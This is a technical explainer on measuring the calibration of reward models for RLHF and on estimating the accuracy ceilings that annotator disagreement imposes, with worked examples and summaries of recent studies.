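The developer sets aside some prompts, with all their pairs, before training. The held-out labels should be individual votes or vote shares. Majority labels exaggerate agreement, so they would make a perfectly calibrated reward model look underconfident.

The next step is to group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and count how often annotators chose the response that the reward model scored higher. For example, the test might use 1,000 pairs with one vote each.

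| Predicted probability for the favourite | Pairs | Annotators chose the favourite | Observed frequency (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 | 220 | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 (0.61–0.72) | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.15 |

On a plot of observed frequency against predicted probability, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The points in this example lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of pairs. Here it is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.104. Real predictions take many values, so developers usually sort them into about ten bins of equal width and use the average prediction in each.

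Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance with 200 pairs in each of five bins between 50% and 100%, and about 0.07 with 20 pairs in each. To find the range expected from chance, a developer can draw artificial votes from the model's own predictions, compute the ECE and repeat this 1,000 times. Resampling whole prompts is best for confidence intervals, since votes on the same prompt are not independent.

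A model can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. For example, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero if we enter each pair in both orders. The Brier score and the log loss penalize such uninformative predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the log loss is the held-out loss described earlier. Neither can reach zero when annotators disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, perfect predictions still have a Brier score of 0.21 and a log loss of 0.61, so these measures are most useful for comparing models on the same votes.

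### Scoring only the chosen response

Most preference files list a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for each pair. Binning pairs by the probability the model gave to the chosen response can't test calibration, because the chosen response won in every row and its observed win rate is therefore 100% in every bin.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 70% chance that annotators will choose its favourite in each of 100 pairs, and they choose it in exactly 70. The model is perfectly calibrated, but in the file the chosen response has a predicted probability of 0.7 in 70 rows and 0.3 in the other 30. Comparing these predictions with 100%, because the chosen response was chosen in every row, gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. Shen and colleagues point out that only a predictor that is always certain and always right could reach zero when scored this way.

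They correct this by entering each pair twice, once with the chosen response first and a label of 1, and once with the rejected response first and a label of 0. The predictions of 0.7 then have 70 labels of 1 and 30 of 0, the predictions of 0.3 have the reverse, and the ECE is zero. Picking the order at random also works but adds noise. Using only the favourite, as in the table above, gives the same ECE but shows only half of the plot.

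*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward model uncertainty, explains how to read the full calibration plot, which is symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, lying above it on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped.

Entering each pair twice does not double the evidence, so confidence intervals should count each vote once. An AI judge that reads both responses together also has to judge each pair in both orders, because the probabilities it gives in the two orders may not add up to 1.

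### What flipped labels do to accuracy and confidence

Shen and colleagues developed this correction in a study of how to compare preference datasets. They started with language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters and trained them as reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They then varied the amount of data, the share of flipped labels and the similarity of the two responses.

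Accuracy changed little until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. Flipping moves every preference probability towards 50%, as in the earlier example, but the same response in each pair is still more likely to be preferred. A network with enough data can therefore learn the same order with smaller gaps between scores.

With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but these figures make them look more robust than they are, because random guessing already gets half of the pairs right. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy was 65%, random guessing would have reached 77% of that peak. The highest figures, on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena, are more convincing.

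For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. The ECE fell because the original model was overconfident and the noise made it less so. If the model had been calibrated, the same noise could have made it predict 66% where the true preference probability was 90%. Shen and colleagues measured ECE on RewardBench rather than on held-out votes from the training datasets, so some of the original error may come from the change of task.

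Predictions moved towards 50% faster for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other datasets, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier from the start. This is plausible, since flipping 30% of the labels turns a 95% preference into 68% but a 70% preference into 58%. But they also found that HH-RLHF has many more pairs of similar responses than UltraFeedback, and people may be genuinely divided over which response in those pairs is better.

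More data usually raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, especially for PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added 2.4% to 4.7% on average. More data often did not help on RewardBench, where 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF could do better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses helped mainly the smallest model.

### Repairing overconfidence with a temperature

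Temperature scaling, the usual fix for overconfidence, divides every score difference by the same number, the temperature. The developer chooses the temperature that minimizes the log loss on some held-out votes, then checks calibration on different held-out votes.

In the example above, annotators confirmed predictions of 0.9 only 75% of the time. A prediction of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2 gives 1.10, which is odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. The same temperature turns 0.8 into 0.67 and 0.6 into 0.55, which also match the observed frequencies.

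| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 | 0.679 |
| After a temperature of 2 | 64.5% | 0.000 | 0.222 | 0.635 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Dividing all scores by 2 doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays the same and best-of-N sampling returns the same responses. Two reward models can therefore have very different ECEs and identical best-of-N results. Rescaling also doesn't let the model represent cyclic preferences, since the rescaled scores still put the responses in a single order.

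In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, halving the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the penalty. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and a penalty strength of 1, the best policy gave the three responses 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. After the repair, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the best policy gives the responses 51%, 31% and 19% of the time. The developer could get the same policy by keeping the original scores and setting the penalty strength to 2. If the training code rescales rewards to a fixed spread, the temperature makes no difference.

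### How a wrong model can pass

A Bradley–Terry model can have a pooled ECE of zero while all its predictions are wrong. Suppose people prefer A to C 90% of the time, prefer B to A 70% of the time, and are evenly split between B and C. These preferences violate even the triangle inequality, since 0.7 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting model gives A and B equal scores.

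| Pair | True preference probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B over C | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B over A | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The two predictions of 0.7 are right on average, because the mean of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7. The prediction of 0.5 is also right on average, as it always is when we enter a pair in both orders. The ECE is therefore zero, although every fitted probability is wrong by 20 percentage points.

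Splitting the pairs into groups can reveal such errors. If A, B and C came from three different language models, checking each combination of sources separately would show gaps of 0.2. The most useful splits are by annotator group, topic, difference in length and response source, and what a gap means depends on the split:

- **Annotator group.** If one group prefers a response 90% of the time and an equally large group 50%, a prediction of 70% is right for the population and wrong for both groups. This doesn't refute Bradley–Terry, but it tells the developer whose preferences the reward model misstates.
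- **Topic.** Each prompt has its own scores, so Bradley–Terry can fit strong preferences on coding and weak ones on poetry. If the reward model gets one topic wrong, the likely cause is limited data or a limited network.
- **Length difference or response source.** These vary within a prompt, so a gap may come from a cycle, as in the example, or from a network that has misjudged the value of length or style.

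Small groups give unreliable results. A group with 200 votes has a standard error of about 0.03, so the check would detect a gap of 0.09 about 80% of the time. With 20 groups, we would expect one to fall outside its 95% interval by chance.

A logistic regression makes better use of the votes than splitting them into groups. It predicts each vote from the reward model's log-odds, along with the difference in length and other features. For a calibrated model, the coefficient on the log-odds is 1 and the others are zero. In the example that needed a temperature of 2, the coefficient on the log-odds would be 0.5. A positive coefficient on length means that annotators favour longer responses more than the reward model predicts. If the file records which response annotators saw first, the regression can also estimate their position bias.

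Even correct probabilities for pairs don't determine how often a response is the best of several. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) give an example with three items in *Calibrated Preference Learning*. All six rankings are actually equally likely, but a model assigns a probability of one third each to ABC and CBA, and one twelfth to each of the other four. Every pair is split 50–50 both in reality and in the model, but B comes first a third of the time in reality and only a sixth of the time in the model.

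### Annotators' choices and correct answers

Calibration can mean that predicted probabilities match how often annotators prefer a response, or how often the response is actually better. Only the first kind is relevant to whether Bradley–Terry fits the preference data. Benchmarks usually measure something closer to the second, because they mark one response as correct.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the correct answer on each of 100 questions, and a reward model gives that answer a 70% probability every time. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero against the annotators' votes, but 0.3 against the answer key, where the correct answer always wins and the model looks underconfident. If 70% of annotators instead prefer a confident false answer, a model calibrated to their votes will be wrong on the benchmark with 70% confidence. Fitting a temperature to a benchmark can therefore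 make predictions of human preferences worse.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* aims for calibration to annotators by training several reward functions so that the share of them favouring a response matches the share of annotators who do. The recent measurements below mostly use benchmarks.

### Recent measurements

*RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating uncertainty, using language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and three training datasets. It evaluated on RewardBench only the settings that had first achieved an ECE below 0.05 on about 1,000 validation pairs from UltraFeedback. The low error on RewardBench is therefore partly due to this selection and doesn't tell us how well calibrated an ordinary reward model would be. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50%, and were slightly overconfident when they strongly favoured one response.

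*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The preference probability is the chance that one response's rating is higher than the other's, but the two can also tie. If each response has a 50% chance of a 5 and a 50% chance of a 6, each beats the other 25% of the time and they tie the other 50%, so anyone checking calibration has to decide how to count ties.

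The researchers avoided this problem by testing predictions of absolute quality instead. They grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, then compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Training on preferences and then adding labels for absolute quality reduced the ECE, but the quality labels also lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's ordinary RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. The calibration results don't include a Bradley–Terry model, so they don't show that the new method is better calibrated than the standard one.

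In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 responses from real conversations, using satisfaction levels that an AI model inferred mainly from users' next messages. To measure calibration, they fitted a logistic curve that predicts accuracy from score margins on half of a benchmark, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half. Their ECE therefore measures the error that remains after recalibration on the same benchmark. Their curve also has an intercept, so it can give two responses with equal scores a confidence other than 50%, whereas Bradley–Terry always gives 50%.

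The score margins were still informative. The model got about 78% of all pairs right and 87% of the half with the largest margins, which implies just under 70% for the other half.

| Source | What the predictions were compared with | Selection or repair beforehand | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | RewardBench | None | 0.183; 0.086 with 30% of training labels flipped |
| *RewardUQ* | RewardBench | Settings selected for low ECE on UltraFeedback | Mostly below 0.10 |
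| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Verified quality levels on RewardBench | None reported | 0.267 for the baseline; 0.106 after preference training; 0.052 with quality labels |
| Peng and colleagues | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | Logistic curve fitted to half of the data | 0.028; 0.088 for ArmoRM, an older reward model |

These numbers don't form a ranking, because the tasks and the preparation differ.

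Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties questions, which can have several correct answers. For each question, they used the reward model's scores to assign each of the four responses a probability of being the best. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions.

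Some of this correlation is automatic. If every model were 90% confident on average and overconfident throughout, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 0.1 for a model with 80% accuracy and 0.3 for one with 60%. A model that gave all four responses 25% would have an ECE of zero without distinguishing the correct response from the others. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw reward by the sum of the four, but Bradley–Terry requires taking exponentials first. Without them, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give probabilities of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. This may be a misprint, but anyone repeating the measurement should use the exponentials.

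Another experiment by Thies and colleagues comes closer to testing Bradley–Terry on people's preferences. They used film rankings from 602 people and rankings of German political parties from 170, and trained a separate classifier for each pair of items. This gave the best-calibrated pairwise probabilities of the methods they compared, but calibration became poor when they converted those probabilities into one score per item. A single score may be too restrictive for these preferences, but the datasets are small, and the researchers calibrated the classifiers without recalibrating the scores.

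### What miscalibration can indicate

Overconfidence often comes from overfitting to single votes. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, but the training data have only one vote per pair and the network is large enough to memorize the votes. It can keep reducing the training loss by widening the score gap between the responses in each pair. Even if it always picks the response that 70% prefer on new pairs, its predicted probabilities can be well above 70%.

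| Score gap | Predicted probability | Training loss | Loss on new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.22 |

Accuracy on new votes is 70% in every row, so a developer who monitors only accuracy would miss the problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for reward models trained on labels that record several strengths of preference. Once the scores fit every training label, multiplying them by any number above 1 reduces the loss further. The paper's remedy is a penalty that keeps the scale of the scores from growing.

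The researchers compared their method with ordinary Bradley–Terry training on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model made 433 errors, with an average score gap of 3.83, which corresponds to about 98% confidence in the wrong response. Their model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50. They call this much better calibration, but score gaps depend on the scale of each model's scores. Dividing the Bradley–Terry scores by 7.6 would also reduce the average gap to 0.50 without correcting any errors. They also trained all the models for eight passes through the data, which can easily make a Bradley–Terry model overconfident.

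On a different measure, rescaling did worse than the researchers' method of training scores and thresholds together. They took three reward models already trained with variants of the Bradley–Terry loss and fitted thresholds to the models' scores to predict how strongly annotators preferred a response. The best of these predictions was within one level of the annotators' rating for 48.7% of test pairs, compared with 72.5% for the researchers' method.

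Different patterns of miscalibration suggest different causes:

| Pattern on held-out votes | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Overconfident in every group, and one temperature repairs it | Overfitting; training labels from majorities or with disagreement removed |
| Underconfident in every group | Flipped or careless training labels; held-out labels from majorities or answer keys |
| Accurate near 50% but overconfident near 100% | Occasional random clicks; wrong link function |
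| Too high for some groups and too low for others | No single score; limited network or data; different annotators or responses from those in training |

To check for overfitting, a developer can compare the ECE on training and held-out pairs, then repeat the comparison for a copy of the model saved after one pass through the data. If the early copy is well calibrated and the later one is overconfident, the cause is probably overfitting. If both show the same errors in the same groups, the developer can then collect several votes on each pair in loops of responses from those groups (A against B, B against C, C against A) and test directly whether one score per response fits the votes.

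## Estimating the accuracy ceiling set by annotator disagreement

Developers report accuracy more often than calibration. Accuracy is the share of held-out labels for which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. If annotators disagree, no model can reach 100%. The accuracy ceiling is the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on the same labels. An accuracy of 72% could be close to this ceiling or well below it.

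### From an agreement rate to a range

If 70% of annotators prefer response A to response B, a predictor that always picks A will match a randomly drawn label 70% of the time, and no other predictor can do better. For each pair, the best possible accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p, so

ceiling = average over pairs of max(p, 1 − p)

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use the equivalent formula for the lowest possible error, which is the average across items of the smaller of the two label probabilities. They point out that estimating it requires only the label proportions, not the texts or a trained model.

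Often the only published figure is the agreement rate a, the chance that two annotators make the same choice. For one pair this is p² + (1 − p)². Let d be the distance between p and 1/2. Then

ceiling = 1/2 + average of d

a = 1/2 + 2 × average of d²

Since d is never more than 1/2, d² is never more than d/2, and the ceiling must be at least a. The average of d² is also at least the square of the average of d, which gives an upper limit:

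a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and split evenly on the other 54%, agreement and the accuracy ceiling are both 73%. If all pairs are equally hard, annotators split 84 to 16 on each one, which also gives 73% agreement but a ceiling of 84%.

Suppose a reward model gets 78% of such labels right. Apart from sampling error, this rules out a ceiling of 73%, since no predictor can exceed the ceiling. But the ceiling could still be anywhere from 78% to 84%, so the model may have anywhere from zero to six percentage points left to gain.

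People often mistake the agreement rate for the ceiling, or the disagreement rate for the share of bad labels. With 75% agreement, between 15% and 25% of labels go against the majority preference, so 25% is an upper bound on that share. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) treats it as a lower bound, inferring from agreement rates of 60% to 75% that at least 25% of labels are noise.

### Narrowing the range with more votes

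A third vote on each pair makes the estimate of a more precise but doesn't narrow the range. Three votes split either 3–0 or 2–1, and a already determines how common each split should be. A fourth vote does help, because the share of 3–1 splits depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. All four of these populations have 73% agreement:

| Pairs in the population | 3–1 splits | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
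| 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips | 27% | 73% |
| 66% split 92 to 8, 34% coin flips | 34% | 78% |
| 27% unanimous, 73% split 75 to 25 | 34% | 82% |
| All split 84 to 16 | 39% | 84% |

If a developer finds 73% agreement and 3–1 splits on 34% of pairs, the ceiling must be between 78% and 82%, because the two middle rows are the extreme cases. With 1,800 pairs, the standard error of the share of 3–1 splits is about one percentage point, which is small enough to distinguish these cases.

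Averaging the larger vote share over all pairs overestimates the ceiling. With one vote per pair, the larger share is always 100%. If every pair truly splits 70 to 30, the average is 75% with five votes and 70% with 20. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the bias is always upward. For pairs with a clear favourite, the bias is inversely proportional to the number of votes, but for near-ties it is inversely proportional only to the square root of that number. An even pair, whose true ceiling is 50%, appears to have a ceiling of 69% with five votes and 59% with 20.

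*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids using the same votes twice by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score predictions. For preference data, a developer can use all but one of the votes on a pair to choose the winner, then check that choice against the remaining vote. This underestimates the ceiling because a small number of votes sometimes favors the wrong response. For pairs that split 70 to 30, where the true ceiling is 70%, the estimate is 61% with five votes and 69% with 20. On average, the true ceiling lies between this estimate and the one obtained by using the same votes for both steps.

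The reward model's own probabilities can't replace annotator votes for estimating the ceiling, even if they are well calibrated. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so a ceiling estimated from its probabilities would always equal the model's own accuracy. Ushio and colleagues show that perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate.

The votes must also come from the same kind of annotators, working under the same conditions, as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues describe a set of image labels from people who saw only shrunken versions of the pictures. The shrinking made annotators less certain, which raised the estimated minimum error above the actual error of an existing classifier. If a model beats its ceiling, that is a reason to check for such a mismatch, or for test labels that leaked into the training data.

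*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four public preference datasets with several annotations per pair. MultiPref and the individual HelpSteer2 ratings are the best of these for estimating a ceiling, because filtering has removed some of the disagreement from HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM's preferences come from reward models.

### Majority labels and ties

If each test label is the majority of several votes, the ceiling can be much higher. Suppose agreement between individuals is 73% and each label is the majority of three votes. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, the majority picks the more popular response 93% of the time, so the ceiling rises from 84% to 93%. If they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the ceiling stays at 73%, because the majority on an evenly split pair is still equally likely to favor either response. An accuracy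 of 80% on majority labels is therefore not comparable with 80% on single labels.

The same calculation can be applied to published figures. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that annotators of a set of summary comparisons agreed 72% of the time overall, and that taking the most common choice of three annotators raised agreement to 77%. If the 77% compares one person with the most common choice of three others, the two figures together imply a single-label ceiling of roughly 80%. Agreement was about 65% when both summaries came from the same trained policy and about 80% when a weaker model's summary was compared with a human-written one. Reward models trained for reinforcement learning mostly have to judge pairs from the same policy, which are harder.

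Dropping ties also raises agreement, by an amount that depends on the rule for dropping them. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained in-house annotators and outside annotators judged 209 pairs and could call a tie. The two groups gave the same answer for 70% of pairs. When the researchers considered only pairs with a preference, the groups agreed on 77% and had opposite preferences on 6.5%. The remaining 16.5% must be pairs that only one group called a tie. Dropping those as well would raise agreement to 77 / (77 + 6.5), or 92%. The range formula assumes two possible answers, so it applies only to the 92% figure. It gives a ceiling of 92% to 96%, which covers only pairs on which both groups had a preference.

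### What reaching or missing the ceiling means

A reward model can reach the ceiling even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. In the earlier triple with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.55, all three fitted probabilities are wrong by more than ten percentage points, but the more popular response still scores higher in each pair. The model's accuracy therefore equals the ceiling of 65%.

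Cycles lower accuracy only slightly when they are rare. For Condorcet's three groups, where each majority is two thirds, the accuracy ceiling is 67%. A model that gives each response a single score must rank one of the three pairs against the majority, so its accuracy is at most 56%. If one triple in ten were like this and the scores ranked all the others correctly, overall accuracy would be only 1.1 points below the ceiling. Such cycles would have to occur in nearly half of a dataset's triples to explain a shortfall of five points.

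Misspecification can also lower accuracy when the preferences contain no cycle. In the example where people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 90%, the fitted scores put B first. Their accuracy is 62%, while scores that put A first would reach the ceiling of 68%.

Limited data or a limited network is a more common explanation when accuracy falls short. In Quan's experiments with a small language model of 1.8 billion parameters, a standard reward model for roleplay conversations quickly improved on its training pairs but stalled at 56% on test pairs. Quan then trained six versions of it to judge separate qualities, such as empathy and richness of content, using labels from an AI model. A small network combined their outputs into one score per response, and test accuracy rose to 68%. The final model still used the Bradley–Terry loss, so a failure of the Bradley–Terry assumption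 cannot explain the 12-point gain.

Two comparisons can help find the cause of a shortfall. If accuracy is higher with all the training data than with half of it, more data would probably help. The developer can also train a richer pairwise model, such as one that reads both responses together, on the same data. If it falls equally short, the restriction to one score per response is probably not the main problem. If it does better, the restriction may be the cause, but the richer model may also have learned more from the text, as with the benchmark gains described earlier.

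### Random error and stable disagreement

A 70–30 split among annotators can mean that everyone is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree. The accuracy ceiling is 70% in both cases. Clearer instructions or more careful annotators may reduce random error, but if the disagreement is stable, someone has to decide whose preferences to follow.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) attributes labelling errors to three sources: the difficulty of the item, lasting differences between annotators, and lapses that vary from one occasion to the next. The table shows how repeated judgments by the same person would distinguish the last two for a pair whose judgments split 70 to 30 overall.

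| Annotators | One person's repeats agree | Two people agree | Ceiling if the predictor knows who is judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| 75% of people pick A 90% of the time, and 25% pick it 10% of the time | 82% | 58% | 90% |
| 70% of people always pick A, and 30% always pick B | 100% | 58% | 100% |

The gap between the two agreement rates is twice the variance of the annotators' individual probabilities of picking A. If there is no gap, the annotators are interchangeable and all the disagreement comes from random error. A large gap means people have lasting differences in preference, so a reward model that took the user into account could do better. Putting the repeat agreement rate into the range formula gives the range for that model's accuracy ceiling.

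The ceiling for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can be estimated only from repeat judgments by the same participant, because participants judged answers to their own questions and no pair had a second annotator. In the repeat test described earlier, participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had called it "much better" and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The 74% repeat rate implies a ceiling between 74% and 85% for strong preferences, and the paper's reward model predicted 72.8% of them correctly. However, 46 repeats are too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% interval for the repeat rate runs from about 60% to 84%.

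*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much more stable disagreement. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while ratings by two different people were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time. Preference data may look less stable, because a one-point margin is generous and people may judge similarity more consistently than they choose a favourite.

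Annotators can also rate very simple content inconsistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared 683 pairs of near-identical items from the PRISM dataset, each pair rated by the same annotator on a 0-to-100 scale. In 20% of the pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

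Annotator inconsistency shifted the overall results in a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues note that more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed for such checks.

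Annotators who disagree consistently may not hold different values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Each would repeat their own answers if retested, but better instructions might remove their disagreement. One way to find out is to ask annotators to review their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of whether one sentence follows from another, annotators checked their own labels and explanations, then each other's. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. Part of that increase is automatic, because the checks removed labels that people no longer defended.

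### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, the most detailed study of disagreement in preference data, Zhang and colleagues examined the individual annotations in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They called a pair of responses divided if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

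The researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset to develop a list of ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they agreed on the causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
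| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt, with each response taking a different reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that annotators missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

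Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotator error. The table is good evidence of how the responses differ when annotators disagree, but weaker evidence that the preferences are stable. If one response is long and the other short, a reader can attribute a disagreement to length even if both annotators chose almost at random. Showing that the same people consistently favour short answers would require repeated judgments.

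The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset and tested whether smaller score gaps identified the strongly divided pairs. They measured how often a divided pair had a smaller gap than a high-agreement pair, so guessing gives 50%. Bradley–Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, whether they trained on majority labels or on every annotator's label, which means their score gaps were about as large for divided pairs as for high-agreement pairs.

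The best alternative on MultiPref predicts an average and a spread for each response's reward. It identified divided pairs 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels, but both were 66% accurate. The Bradley–Terry model's lower rate of identifying divided pairs is evidence of poor calibration, but it doesn't show that the model is misspecified, because the formula can represent an evenly divided pair by giving both responses equal rewards.

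Labels on evenly divided pairs are close to coin flips, so removing these pairs from the training data might help. Gooding and Mansoor tested this on the summary comparisons, some of which had 22 votes. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on the same 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

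The set with a spread of agreement levels produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst. On news summaries, the scores from the model trained on a spread of agreement levels best tracked expert ratings of coherence and relevance, while the high-agreement model's scores best tracked ratings of factual consistency. Unanimous comparisons may mostly teach a model to spot obvious flaws. The random set may have had fewer votes per comparison than the others, so we can't attribute its lower accuracy to agreement levels alone. But the study is a reason not to train only on unanimous pairs, even though testing on them would give the highest accuracy ceiling.

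### Automatic estimates of label noise

Some researchers estimate label noise without collecting extra votes. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab is a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. One of the datasets was SHP, which is based on Reddit users' votes on comments.

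| Dataset | Original judgment | Flagged as noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Severity of harm in one response | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Rating of one response | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Rating of one response, by GPT-4 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Comparison of votes on two comments | 47.8% |

These figures count labels that are unlikely according to a classifier's predictions. They do not measure how often annotators disagree, because they use no repeated or additional votes. The paper's method also treats each item as a single response labeled good or bad, not as a pair. The 321,600 items from HH-RLHF are twice its roughly 161,000 training pairs, which suggests that each chosen and rejected response became a separate item.

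That conversion would create apparent noise even if every annotator were consistent. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and annotators always choose the better of two random responses. A classifier given only one response and its exact quality should predict "chosen" if the quality is above 0.5, but it will still be wrong 25% of the time, because good responses sometimes lose to better ones and poor responses sometimes beat worse ones. If responses to the same prompt are similar in quality, the error rate moves towards 50%. This could explain why the two datasets of comparisons have far higher estimates than the three datasets of ratings.

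A low estimate doesn't guarantee agreement either. If annotators share a bias towards long responses, a classifier can learn it, and few labels will contradict its predictions. A dataset can also hide disagreement by keeping only one combined rating.

Such estimates can be checked against the accuracy ceiling they imply. If 48% of SHP's preferences really went against the majority, no predictor could get more than 52% of held-out preferences right, so the estimate must be wrong if a reward model does clearly better. An error would matter because Pan and colleagues use the estimated noise rate to decide how much data their training method should ignore. They tested the method only on the three datasets with low estimates, after flipping some labels themselves. On SHP, it would ignore almost half the data, including many labels that may be correct.

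### Published agreement and accuracy

Few publications report agreement and held-out accuracy for the same data, and those that do often measure them in different ways. For example, in *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs. They trained a small preference model that reached 61.1% accuracy, and compared it with a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%. One designer's performance is a useful benchmark, but a model that has learned what most designers prefer could exceed it. The 2022 and 2024 figures in the table describe much older models than those now in use.

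| Source | Agreement | Ceiling on single labels | Held-out accuracy | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | About 73% | 73–84% | 72% for annotators in the training data, 70% for new ones | None major |
| Quan, 2024 (history) | 74% | 74–85% | 68% on roleplay | Annotators discussed the labels until they agreed, which raises the ceiling |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | 39% of pairs divided | Requires the individual votes | 66% | No simple agreement rate |
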